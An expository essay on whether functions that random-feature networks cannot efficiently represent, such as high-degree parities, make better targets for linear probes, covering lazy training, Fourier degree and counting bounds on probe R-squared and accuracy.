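# Functions that random features cannot efficiently represent, and whether they make good probe targets

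## Random features, trained features and linear probes

A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or an object's position in a picture. When the prediction succeeds, people often conclude that the network has learned to represent the property. But probes are often accurate on untrained networks with random weights too, so success alone does not show that the network learned anything. Some functions of the input cannot be accurately predicted this way from a random network unless it is enormous, yet trained networks of ordinary size can learn several of them. These functions look like better probe targets, because the random starting weights could not explain a probe's success. The strength of this argument depends partly on mathematical results and partly on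 assumptions that those results do not settle.

### Feature maps and random features

A network receives an input x, a list of d numbers, and passes it through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its own weights w, adds up the products (a sum abbreviated w·x) and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to the result. The usual σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. A two-layer network has one layer of N neurons followed by a weighted sum:

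f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x)

The inner weights w define a feature map, which turns an input into a vector of N activations, where N is the width. The outer weights a form the linear readout. The same split works at any layer of a deeper network, with everything up to that layer as the feature map.

In a random-feature model, the experimenter draws the inner weights at random, freezes them, and fits only the readout weights a. The output is linear in a, so the fitting is ordinary linear regression. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, trace the idea as far back as the random connections in Rosenblatt's perceptron of the 1950s. Rahimi and Recht (2007) introduced its modern form in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* as a faster substitute for kernel methods, which predict from a similarity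 score between pairs of data points. One of their features projects the input onto a random direction and takes the cosine of the result. With enough such features, the inner product of two feature vectors approximates the similarity score. On a census regression task with 119 inputs, 500 cosine features gave an error of 5% in 36 seconds, while an exact kernel machine gave 9% in 13 minutes. On a forest-cover dataset, however, a model with 5,000 cosine features misclassified 11.6% of the test points, compared with 2.2% for the exact machine.

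A simple example shows how random weights can be useful without being chosen for the task. Suppose the input is a single number x and the target is |x|. No linear function of x fits this target, but |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so a linear readout of ReLU neurons fits it exactly if one neuron has a positive weight and another has a negative one. If each sign is equally likely, N random neurons fail only when all N signs agree, which happens with probability 2/2^N, or 1 in 512 for ten neurons. Random weights work less well with 100 inputs and the target |x₁|, because the useful neurons are now those whose weights point nearly along the first axis, and a random direction in 100 dimensions typically has a cosine of magnitude about 0.1 with any given axis.

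### Lazy training and feature learning

Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights, inner weights as well as the readout, in the direction that reduces the error. But very wide networks can fit their training data while the inner weights hardly move, so their features stay close to the random ones they started with. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave the first explicit description of this regime.

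The mathematics is a first-order Taylor expansion. Write θ for all the weights together and θ₀ for their values at the start. If θ stays close to θ₀, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀)

and the right-hand side is linear in θ. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) is just another feature map, fixed at initialisation, and the linear model built on it is the tangent model. For a two-layer network Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, write the features out. Differentiating with respect to the readout weight aᵢ gives σ(wᵢ·x), the random features again. Differentiating with respect to the inner weights wᵢ gives σ′(wᵢ·x)x, which is d numbers for each neuron. A network with 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons therefore has 1,000 random features and 100,000 tangent features.

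In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named the lazy regime, in which a network and its linearised copy follow nearly the same path until training stops. They argued that this regime results more from the scale of the model's output than from the network's width. If the output starts at zero and the whole model is multiplied by a large factor α, a tiny change in the weights produces all the change in output that the task requires. Over a fixed training time, the weights move by an amount of order 1/α, and the gap between the real and linearised outputs shrinks at the same rate. Chizat and colleagues also found that standard convolutional image networks did worse when forced into this regime, no better than some classical linear methods, so lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of deep learning.

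In feature learning, by contrast, training changes the inner weights enough to change which functions a linear readout can fit. The boundary between the two cases is not entirely sharp. A network's output is a linear readout of its last hidden layer, so a probe fitted there can recover whatever the network has fitted, even if the network learned it lazily, through its many tangent features, without any single neuron moving far. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) argues that the accuracy of a final-layer probe matches the network's own test accuracy under lazy training but can differ from it under feature learning.

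### Probes, scores and untrained networks

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe under that name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. To train a probe, researchers run labelled inputs through a frozen network, record the activations at one layer, and fit a linear classifier or regression that predicts the label from those activations. They then score the probe on held-out inputs. A label is decodable if the score is good.

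For a yes-or-no label, the usual score is accuracy, the share of held-out inputs on which the probe is right. The baseline is always guessing the more common answer, which is right 50% of the time if the two answers are equally common and more often otherwise. For a numerical label, the usual score is R-squared, which is 1 minus the probe's mean squared error divided by the variance of the label. Always predicting the average scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. A bad probe can score below 0 on held-out inputs, though the best linear readout never does.

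R-squared and accuracy can give quite different impressions of the same probe. Suppose a balanced yes-or-no label takes the values +1 and −1, and the probe's output is the label plus Gaussian noise, rescaled to minimize squared error. An R-squared of 0.1 then corresponds to an accuracy of about 63%, and 0.2 to about 69%. A probe can therefore have respectable accuracy while missing most of the variance in the label. This matters because theorems about random features usually concern squared error, while experiments on language models usually report accuracy.

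Probe scores also depend on how the experimenter defines the label. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on transcripts of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75%. Probes for whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99% on the same network, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing.

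A successful probe can also be weak evidence, as probes on untrained networks show. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, fitted classifiers to the activations of recurrent language networks. An untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the best trained one at tagging parts of speech and within 8 points on a finer grammatical task. When they cut the classifier's training data to 1%, the untrained network did worse than simply giving each word its most frequent tag. They attribute these results to random activations preserving the identity of neighbouring words, which lets a classifier with plenty of examples memorise which tags go with which words. They also found that neighbouring words were easier to recover from the untrained network than from any trained one. Their classifiers had a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, so they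 could memorise more than a linear probe can.

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) trained linear probes on the 768 activations of an image network to predict the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The average R-squared was 0.88 for the pretrained network and 0.33 for an untrained copy. The untrained copy's score doubled to 0.66 once they tuned the penalty that keeps the probe's weights small.

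The explanation for the toy case holds more generally. Kutluozen and colleagues derive from random-feature theory that if the label belongs to the class of functions that the limiting kernel can express, a wide enough random layer will, with high probability, admit a linear readout with arbitrarily small error. For rich kernels, this class approximates almost any smooth function well. In one of their simulations, random features matched trained ones at a width of about 100. The theorem does not specify the width needed, which varies enormously with the function. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) organise the theory in their survey, *Random Features for Kernel Approximation*, around how many random features a task needs. For the parity of several bits (their product, with each bit written as +1 or −1) or a polynomial that multiplies many inputs together, the number can exceed the width of any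 practical network.

### Four premises and a conclusion

That suggests a stricter kind of probing experiment, with a label that random features cannot support. Spelled out, the inference runs:

- (A) No untrained network of this size and design supports a probe for label y on these inputs.
- (B) A probe on the trained network predicts y on held-out inputs.
- (C) The probe did not compute y itself.
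- (D) Training could make y decodable only by forming a representation of y.
- Conclusion: the network has learned to represent y.

A label that satisfies (A) is a hard-for-random label. A random draw could in principle land on the trained weights, so (A) should be read as saying that an untrained network drawn in the usual way fails to carry the label except with negligible probability. (A) also depends on the network's size and design and on the inputs, so a theorem about one idealised random layer on evenly spread inputs may not apply to a transformer reading English. Researchers can test (A) by experiment instead. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) does something similar, calling information "emergent" from pre-training only where there is a gap over a random baseline of the same architecture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability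 studies in general should use the randomised network as their null hypothesis. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to social emotions in a dead salmon.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses (C) with a control task, in which every word type gets an arbitrary label that it keeps wherever it appears. Nothing in the network corresponds to these labels, so only the probe itself can learn them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy. For a linear probe, though, (C) depends on (A). Random-feature models show that a linear readout of enough generic features can compute y, and (A) rules this out because the number of features needed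 would be too large.

The argument depends most on (D), which is also the hardest premise to check. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews one reason for caution. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data in which some linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task, but probes could still recover the property. Training may also make a label y decodable indirectly, for example by picking out the few inputs on which y depends, so that generic features of those inputs are enough to decode it. The following sections test the premises in turn, starting with (A).

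### Two senses of "represents"

The conclusion that a network represents y is also ambiguous. In the weak sense, it means that a probe can read y off the network's activations. In the strong sense, it means that the network computes y and then uses the result to produce its output. All four premises concern what a probe can read. If they hold, a hard-for-random label gives some evidence that the network computes y, because something must compute what random features cannot, but it gives no evidence that the network uses y.

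Even in a large language model, the layer where a probe reads information best can be the layer where that information affects the output least. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 research-planning conversations between people of four levels of expertise, none of whom stated their credentials. A probe for the partner's level did best at layer 8 of 80, with an accuracy of 0.79 against a chance level of 0.25, and fell to near chance by layer 40. They then took pairs of conversations that differed in one participant's expertise and added the difference in activations at a chosen layer. Adding it at layer 8 shifted a readout at the final layer by 1% of the full difference, while adding it at layer 36 shifted the readout by 86%. Some of that rise is expected, because a later change has fewer layers left to pass through. The effect on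 next-token predictions is stronger evidence. Late changes replaced about one in three of the five most likely next tokens, while changes at layer 8 replaced almost none. These results come from one model and a small set of invented conversations.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds a similar split within a single probe that separates true from false statements in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations into many separate features. It ranked these features by how closely they line up with the probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour is to them. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing the features common to both flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for an equal number that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The probe's weights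 alone don't distinguish the shared features from those that mattered only to the probe.

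## Parities, polynomial degree and single-index functions

Premise (A) requires labels that a probe on an untrained network cannot predict. Theorists usually look for them among parities, high-degree polynomials, and functions that depend on only one direction of the input. The smallest example is the XOR of two bits.

### XOR and the 75% baseline

Suppose a and b are two yes-or-no properties of the input, each written as 0 or 1. Their XOR is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A linear classifier adds up a score ua + vb + c and answers 1 when the score is positive. To reproduce XOR, the score has to meet one condition in each of the four cases:

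| a | b | XOR | OR | Condition for XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | c ≤ 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | v + c > 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | u + c > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | u + v + c ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives u + v + 2c > 0, and adding the top and bottom ones gives u + v + 2c ≤ 0, so no choice of u, v and c satisfies all four.

The score a + b − 0.5 gives a linear classifier for OR, which differs from XOR only when a and b both hold. If the four cases are equally common, this classifier gets XOR right 75% of the time. More generally, a linear classifier can get any three of the four cases right, so the best one has an accuracy of 1 minus the frequency of the rarest case. If a and b each hold for 10% of inputs, independently, both hold for only 1%, and a linear classifier on a and b alone can reach 99% accuracy on their XOR.

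When the four cases are equally common, XOR equals 1 with probability ½ whether a is 0 or 1, and the same goes for b. The best linear regression on a and b therefore predicts ½ everywhere and has an R-squared of 0. Logistic regression, a common way to fit a probe, also ends up with zero weights on perfectly balanced data. A linear classifier of a and b can reach at most 75% accuracy, and a fitted probe may or may not reach that, depending on small imbalances in the sample.

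### Parities

XOR has a simpler form if +1 stands for false and −1 for true. The product x₁x₂ is then −1 exactly when the two bits differ. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, use the general definition, in which the parity of a set S of bits is their product:

χ_S(x) = product of xᵢ over all i in S

The parity of a set S of ±1 bits is +1 if an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. Flipping any single bit in S flips the parity.

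If the inputs are uniform, meaning that the bits are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, then any two distinct parities are uncorrelated. The proof takes two lines:

1. χ_S(x)·χ_T(x) is the product of the bits that lie in exactly one of S and T, because every shared bit appears squared and xᵢ² = 1.
2. The average of a product of independent bits is the product of their averages, which is 0 unless there are no bits left, that is, unless S = T.

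For example, x₁x₂ times x₂x₃ is x₁x₃, which averages 0. Barak and colleagues point out that a predictor based on nine of the ten relevant bits and one wrong bit is therefore right 50% of the time, the same as one based on ten wrong bits, so correlation with the label doesn't show that a guess is close.

### Every function of bits is a sum of parities

O'Donnell (2021), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, builds the whole subject on the fact that parities are enough to express any function of d bits. There are 2^d possible inputs, so the functions on them form a space of dimension 2^d. There are also 2^d parities, one for each set of bits, counting the empty set, whose parity is the constant 1. They are uncorrelated, so none is a combination of the others, and together they span the space. Any function f therefore has exactly one expansion

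f(x) = sum over all S of c_S·χ_S(x), where c_S is the average of f(x)·χ_S(x)

This is the Fourier expansion of f. The degree of f is the size of the largest set S with a nonzero coefficient, which is also the definition in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026). A parity of k bits has degree k. Using 0 and 1 for the bits changes the coefficients but not the degree. For example, XOR becomes a + b − 2ab, which still contains a product of two variables.

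The majority of three bits, Maj, shows how the calculation goes. It returns whichever sign occurs at least twice.

- For x₁ alone, the majority agrees with x₁ unless x₂ and x₃ both oppose it, which happens a quarter of the time. The average of Maj·x₁ is ¾ − ¼ = ½, and by symmetry the same holds for x₂ and x₃.
- For a pair such as x₁x₂, flipping all three bits reverses the majority but leaves the pair unchanged, so the contributions cancel and the coefficient is 0. The constant term vanishes for the same reason.
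- For x₁x₂x₃, the two inputs on which all bits agree have a product equal to the majority. On the other six, the dissenting bit makes the product the opposite of the majority. The coefficient is (2 − 6)/8 = −½.

The result is

Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)

Because the parities are uncorrelated, the variance of a function is the sum of its squared coefficients, excluding the constant. For the majority of three bits, this is 4 × ¼ = 1. The best linear readout of the raw bits captures the three linear terms, so its R-squared is 0.75. But the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is exactly the majority, so a linear probe scored by accuracy can get this degree-3 label right every time.

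The last coefficient implies that Maj and x₁x₂x₃ disagree on six of the eight inputs, so the opposite of the majority predicts the parity of three bits with 75% accuracy. A threshold on the number of −1s gives at best 69% for four bits and 62% for ten, even though a linear readout of the bits has an R-squared of 0 for all these parities. Accuracy above 50% on any parity of two or more bits is therefore not enough to show that a probe has found more than the bits themselves.

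### How many there are at each degree

With d bits, there are "d choose k" parities of exactly k bits. For 100 bits, there are 100 parities of one bit, 4,950 of two, 161,700 of three and 3,921,225 of four. The number peaks at about 10²⁹ when k = 50, then falls symmetrically to 100 parities of 99 bits and one of all 100. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) studies parities of all or nearly all of the bits.

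These counts matter because a feature map of limited width can support only a limited number of uncorrelated labels, as the next section proves. Only one label has degree 100, so the count for that degree does not show that such a map cannot support it.

### Gaussian and spherical inputs

Theorems about random networks often assume inputs that are real numbers, usually independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Products of variables are no longer enough, because x² is not constant, and plain powers are correlated with each other. The average of x·x³ is 3, for instance. The remedy is to subtract from each power whatever the lower powers already explain. Removing 3x from x³ gives x³ − 3x, whose average product with x is 3 − 3 = 0. Scaled to variance 1, the first few of these Hermite polynomials are

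h₁(x) = x, h₂(x) = (x² − 1)/√2, h₃(x) = (x³ − 3x)/√6

For d inputs, the building blocks are products such as h₂(x₁)·h₁(x₅), whose degree is the sum of the individual degrees, here 3. O'Donnell shows that every function of finite variance has a unique expansion in these products, and the coefficients are again averages. A product of distinct variables such as x₁x₂x₃ is already a building block, so it has the same degree for Gaussian inputs as for bits.

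A second common choice is inputs spread evenly over a sphere. The building blocks are then spherical harmonics, and Ghorbani and colleagues give the formula for their number at each degree. For d = 100:

| Degree | Parities | Hermite products | Spherical harmonics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 5,050 | 5,049 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 171,700 | 171,600 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 4,421,275 | 4,416,225 |
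| 100 | 1 | 4.5 × 10⁵⁸ | 3.4 × 10⁵⁸ |

At degree 2 the sphere has one fewer function than the Gaussian, because the sum of the squared coordinates is constant on the sphere. The three columns are close at low degrees, so results for one kind of input tend to resemble results for the others. The columns diverge at high degrees. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that the number of spherical harmonics never falls as the degree grows, so the sphere has no counterpart to the single parity of all the bits.

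### Single-index functions

A function can have a high degree in many variables and still be simple to describe. *Joint Learning in the Gaussian Single Index Model* (2025) defines a single-index model as one in which the label depends on a Gaussian input only through its projection onto one direction:

y = g(w·x) + noise

Here the index vector w is a fixed vector of length 1, and the link function g is a function of one number. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) treats this as the simplest case of a multi-index model, which uses a few projections, far fewer than d.

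The standard example is a single ReLU neuron, with g(z) = max(0, z). Since max(0, z) = ½(z + |z|), the neuron is half a linear function plus half an even one, and its Hermite expansion has no odd terms above degree 1. Squaring the coefficients listed in *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024) and dividing by the total variance gives 73% of the variance to the linear term, 23% to the quadratic term, 2% to degree 4 and a little over 1% to all higher degrees together. The expansion never ends, so the exact degree is infinite, but cutting it off at a modest degree is still accurate. *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (2020) shows that a polynomial of degree on the order of δ^(−4/3) comes within a root-mean-square error of δ, so halving the error takes about 2.5 times the degree.

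So a linear function of the input explains 73% of the variance of a single ReLU neuron, and a feature map that contains all the linear functions but no quadratic ones would miss only the remaining 27%. The quadratic part is hard to capture a few terms at a time. If w spreads its weight evenly over 100 inputs, h₂(w·x) is a sum of 5,050 Hermite products of degree 2, each accounting for at most 0.02% of its variance.

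Other link functions put more of their variance at high degrees. With g = h₄, the function has no part of degree 1, 2 or 3, so a linear or quadratic model explains none of its variance. The lowest degree present, called the information exponent, also affects how easily gradient training finds w. When there is a linear part, a crude method is enough to find w. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) begins with an estimator from 1982 that averages the inputs, each multiplied by its label. For a noiseless ReLU neuron, that average converges to ½w.

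### Degree, variables, steepness and computation

People often call a function "complex" without saying in what respect. At least four properties go by that name, and they can come apart.

The theorems on random features mostly use degree, which differs from the number of relevant variables, meaning the inputs that can affect the function's output. The sum of 100 bits has 100 relevant variables and degree 1. O'Donnell's selection function uses x₁ to choose whether to return x₂ or x₃, so it has three relevant variables, but its expansion ½(x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂ + x₁x₃) has degree 2. On bits, the degree can't exceed the number of relevant variables, and the two are equal for any parity and for the majority of three bits. On Gaussian inputs the degree can be larger, since h₁₀(x₁) has degree 10 and one relevant variable.

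Steepness is how fast the output changes as the input moves. For Gaussian inputs, the average squared slope of a function with variance 1 equals its average degree, with each degree weighted by its share of the variance. A function that lies entirely at degree 50 therefore has a root-mean-square slope of about 7. But a function can be very steep in one place and still be mostly low-degree. The sign of x₁ jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, which makes its average squared slope infinite, yet a linear function explains 64% of its variance.

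Classical approximation theory uses smoothness instead of degree, and Ghorbani and colleagues explain why this helps little when there are many inputs. For functions of d inputs with r well-behaved derivatives, the worst-case error of a two-layer network with N freely chosen neurons shrinks like N^(−r/(d−1)), times a constant that depends on d in an unspecified way. With d = 100, r = 2 and a million neurons, N^(−r/(d−1)) is still 0.76.

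The number of steps a computation takes is a separate measure. A circuit that combines bits in pairs can compute the parity of 100 bits in seven rounds, and a single neuron with an unusual activation function can do it in one. Barak and colleagues point out that the sum of the k relevant bits determines how many of them are −1, so a neuron whose activation function zigzags between +1 and −1 as that sum changes outputs the parity exactly. Every parity on bits is therefore a function of one projection. When the projection direction has length 1, the zigzag needs a slope of √k, which is 10 for 100 bits.

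A long computation can also produce a very simple function. Suppose the label is one of 100 input bits, and the last two digits of the billionth prime number determine which one. Working out the label from that definition takes a lot of arithmetic, but the function has degree 1 and one relevant variable, and a linear probe on the raw input can find the right bit from examples without computing the prime. The relevant bits of a parity can also be easy to find from examples, even when its degree is high. In arithmetic modulo 2 a parity is a linear equation, so Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, quickly recovers the set S of relevant bits when the labels contain no errors.

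## The counting bound on how many parities a fixed set of features can hold

A layer with N activations supports readouts with low squared error for at most about N uncorrelated labels. With 100 uniform input bits, readouts from a layer of 4,096 activations must have high squared error on almost all of the 3.9 million four-bit parities. The bound applies to any feature map, random or trained. But it only limits squared error, and a probe can sometimes have good accuracy despite high squared error.

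### Deriving the bound

Take inputs of d independent fair bits and any N functions of them as the activations.

1. A linear readout outputs a weighted sum of the activations. These sums form a linear space of some dimension M, which is at most N. An intercept only adds a constant, which is uncorrelated with every parity of one or more bits, so we can subtract each activation's average and ignore the intercept.
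2. Pick M functions e₁, …, e_M that span this space, are uncorrelated with each other and have variance 1.
3. The readout with the smallest mean squared error for a parity χ_S is c₁e₁ + … + c_M e_M, where c_j is the average of χ_S(x)·e_j(x). Because χ_S has variance 1, the R-squared of this readout is c₁² + … + c_M².
4. Now hold e_j fixed and add up c_j² over all the parities. If we subtract from e_j the part that each parity explains, the remainder has a variance of 1 minus this sum. A variance can't be negative, so the sum is at most 1. This is Bessel's inequality.
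5. Adding up over the M functions gives

sum over S of R²(χ_S) ≤ M ≤ N

Since the parities span every function of the bits, the R-squared values over all parities of one or more bits sum to exactly M. This total can be concentrated on a few parities or spread over many. For example, a ReLU neuron that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂) outputs 2 when both bits are +1 and 0 otherwise, which equals ½(1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂). A readout of this one activation has an R-squared of ⅓ for each of x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, and 0 for every other parity.

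Dividing the budget by the number of k-bit parities bounds their average R-squared. For 100 bits and a width of 4,096:

| Bits in the parity | Number of parities | Average R-squared, at most | Width needed for an average of 0.9, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 0.83 | 4,455 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 0.025 | 145,530 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 0.001 | 3,529,103 |

The bound applies to the best possible readout, so a probe fitted to a finite sample can't beat it on fresh inputs, except through sampling noise in the score.

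For a network under lazy training, N should count the tangent features. A two-layer network with 100 inputs and 4,096 neurons has 101 per neuron, or 413,696 in total. The bound then places no limit on three-bit parities, but it limits the average R-squared to at most 0.11 for four-bit parities and 0.005 for five-bit parities. So if training makes a three-bit parity decodable in such a network, this bound does not rule out that the training was lazy.

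### From the average to one particular parity

A bound on the average still allows individual parities to exceed it. For example, a hand-built feature map can include x₁x₂x₃x₄ as one of its activations, and a probe for that parity then has an R-squared of 1. So no theorem can show that every feature map fails to represent a particular parity.

Random weights have a symmetry that removes this loophole. Suppose every neuron in the first layer draws its weights independently from the same distribution for each input coordinate. Renaming the coordinates then leaves the distribution over networks unchanged, but it can turn any four-bit parity into any other. All four-bit parities therefore have the same expected R-squared, which can't exceed the bound on their average. Since R-squared is never negative for the best readout, the probability that it reaches t for a given k-bit parity is at most

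N / (t × number of k-bit parities)

At a width of 4,096, the chance that a random layer represents a given four-bit parity with an R-squared of at least 0.1 is at most about 1%. For three bits, the same formula gives a weaker bound of 25%. The argument uses only the symmetry of the first layer, so it also covers deeper fully connected networks. It fails for convolutional networks, which treat neighbouring inputs differently from distant ones.

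The chance is much smaller without a fitted readout. Barak and colleagues note that under standard architectures and initialisations, the probability that a random network's output correlates appreciably with a given sparse parity is exponentially small in the number of input bits.

When designing a probe test, an experimenter can also randomize the label. For any feature map of width 4,096 that is fixed in advance, picking the parity's four bits at random gives an expected R-squared of at most 0.001.

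### Trained layers

At most N/t parities can reach an R-squared of t, because otherwise the sum of their R-squared values would exceed N. At a width of 4,096, at most 4,551 parities can reach 0.9, which is 0.12% of the four-bit ones. The derivation doesn't assume random weights, so the same limit holds for a trained layer, although training can change which parities reach 0.9.

The same count is much less informative for two bits. There are only 4,950 two-bit parities, and the bound allows a single layer to support 92% of them at an R-squared of 0.9. The count alone therefore doesn't make it surprising if a probe finds the XOR of two properties in a wide layer.

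The bound limits linear readouts, not information, since even a plain copy of the input bits contains everything needed to compute every parity.

### Dimension complexity and statistical-query dimension

Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, describes dimension complexity, the standard measure of how many fixed features a class of functions needs. It is the smallest number of fixed features from which a linear readout can match the sign of any function in the class on every input. If the class is written as a table of signs, with a row for each function and a column for each input, its dimension complexity is the table's sign-rank, the smallest rank of any matrix whose entries have those signs.

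That definition allows no errors, but a learner can tolerate some. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, allow errors and also let the feature map be random, as it is in a random-feature model. They ask how many features are needed for the best readout to have an expected loss of at most ε on every function in the class. For one class of 2ⁿ functions on n bits, they show that representing every function without errors takes at least 2 to the power of a constant times n^(1/4) features, while on the order of n⁴/ε features are enough when the readouts may misclassify a fraction ε of the inputs.

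For squared error, they prove that approximating all parities on n bits with loss at most ε takes at least (1 − 2ε)·2ⁿ features. Their loss is half the squared error, so 1 − 2ε is the R-squared for parities, and the theorem is the counting bound applied to all the parities at once. With 20 bits and an R-squared of 0.9, the minimum is about 944,000 features. The theorem also covers random feature maps, so randomising the features does not lower this minimum.

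Kamath and colleagues state the general form of their result using the statistical-query dimension, which comes from a model where the learner sees no individual examples. In this model, described in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, 2026), the learner names a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives its average to within a tolerance τ. Kamath and colleagues define the statistical-query dimension of a class as the largest t for which the class contains t functions with mean square 1 and pairwise correlations of at most 1/(2t). For the parities on n bits it is 2ⁿ, since all their correlations are 0. The number of features needed for any class is at least (1 − 4ε) times its statistical-query dimension, which is 80% of it at an R-squared of 0.9. This extends the counting bound to functions that are only nearly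 uncorrelated, and Kamath and colleagues use it to strengthen a theorem about random features and single ReLU neurons.

Bessel's inequality also explains why a large statistical-query dimension makes learning slow. If the tolerance is τ, a query can have a correlation larger than τ with at most 1/τ² parities. Zero is an acceptable answer for all the others, so the query can't tell them apart. With a tolerance of 0.1, each query rules out at most 100 candidates, and finding one four-bit parity among 3.9 million takes about 39,000 queries.

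A class with large dimension complexity can still be easy to learn by some methods. Gaussian elimination learns parities quickly, and Patel and Barzilai both construct classes that can be learned under any input distribution far more efficiently than with a fixed feature map.

### Why accuracy can escape the bound

The counting proof doesn't carry over to accuracy. It uses the dimension of the linear space formed by the outputs of a linear readout, but the outputs no longer form a linear space once a threshold turns them into yes-or-no answers.

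Suppose a layer has 4,950 activations, one for the product of each pair of the 100 input bits. These activations are the two-bit parities themselves, so they use up the whole budget, and the R-squared of every four-bit parity is exactly 0. Now choose any four bits and add up their six pairwise products:

| How many of the four bits are −1 | Share of inputs | Sum of the six products | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
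| 0 or 4 | 2/16 | 6 | +1 |
| 1 or 3 | 8/16 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 6/16 | −2 | +1 |

A classifier that adds the six pairwise products of four ±1 bits, and answers +1 when the sum is below −1 and −1 otherwise, gets the parity of the four bits right on 14 of the 16 patterns. This classifier is linear in the layer's activations, so 4,950 activations are enough for 87.5% accuracy on each of 3.9 million four-bit parities. The R-squared is still 0 because the two errors are large. The output −1 minus the sum has size 1 and the right sign on 14 patterns, but size 7 and the wrong sign on the other two, so the errors exactly cancel the agreement.

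Allowing products of more bits raises the accuracy, but the R-squared stays at 0 until the four-bit products themselves appear:

| Products available | Number of activations | R-squared for a four-bit parity | Accuracy within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bits | 100 | 0 | 69% |
| Pairs | 4,950 | 0 | 87.5% |
| Singles, pairs and triples | 166,750 | 0 | 94% |
| Four-bit products | 3,921,225 | 1 | 100% |

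A fitted probe would probably not find these classifiers. As with the balanced XOR, least squares and logistic regression both give zero weights when the label is uncorrelated with every activation. For logistic regression, zero weights minimize the loss because the loss is convex and its gradient is zero there. On the pairwise products, both methods would score about 50% on fresh inputs.

That protection disappears when some readout classifies every input correctly. Logistic regression without a weight penalty then keeps increasing its weights in a direction that separates the two answers, and with enough data its accuracy approaches 100%, however low the R-squared is. In the next example, this happens for every parity at once.

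### Exact classification

Three features are enough to classify all four parities of two bits, counting the constant:

| x₁ | x₂ | Features |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| +1 | −1 | (0, 1, 0) |
| −1 | +1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| −1 | −1 | (1, 1, 1) |

The readout weights (1, 1, −3) give 1, 1, −3 and −1 on the four rows, which have the same signs as x₁. The weights (1, −3, 1) match the signs of x₂, (3, −1, −1) match those of x₁x₂, and (1, 1, 1) give positive values on every row, which matches the constant parity. If we score each parity as 1 minus the mean squared error of its least-squares readout with no intercept, all four score 0.75, and the scores add up to 3, the number of features.

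The same construction works for 20 bits split into ten pairs, with three features per pair. Multiplying one feature from each pair in every possible combination gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 features. The sign of a product is the product of the signs, so these features classify all 1,048,576 parities without error. However, the squared-error score of each parity is only 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06.

The number of features can't shrink much further. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* (Bindua, Hatami and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Forster that exact classification of all parities on m bits takes at least √(2ᵐ) features. This minimum grows exponentially with the number of bits, from 1,024 features for 20 bits to about 10¹⁵ for 100 bits.

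Much less is known when the classifier may make mistakes. Bindua and colleagues show that if each readout may be wrong on a fixed fraction ε of inputs, under any input distribution, the number of features needed is at least proportional to m and at most about m^(√m·log(1/ε)), up to a constant in the exponent. The upper bound is far below √(2ᵐ) when m is large. Its proof uses random polynomials of degree about √m that equal the parity on most inputs.

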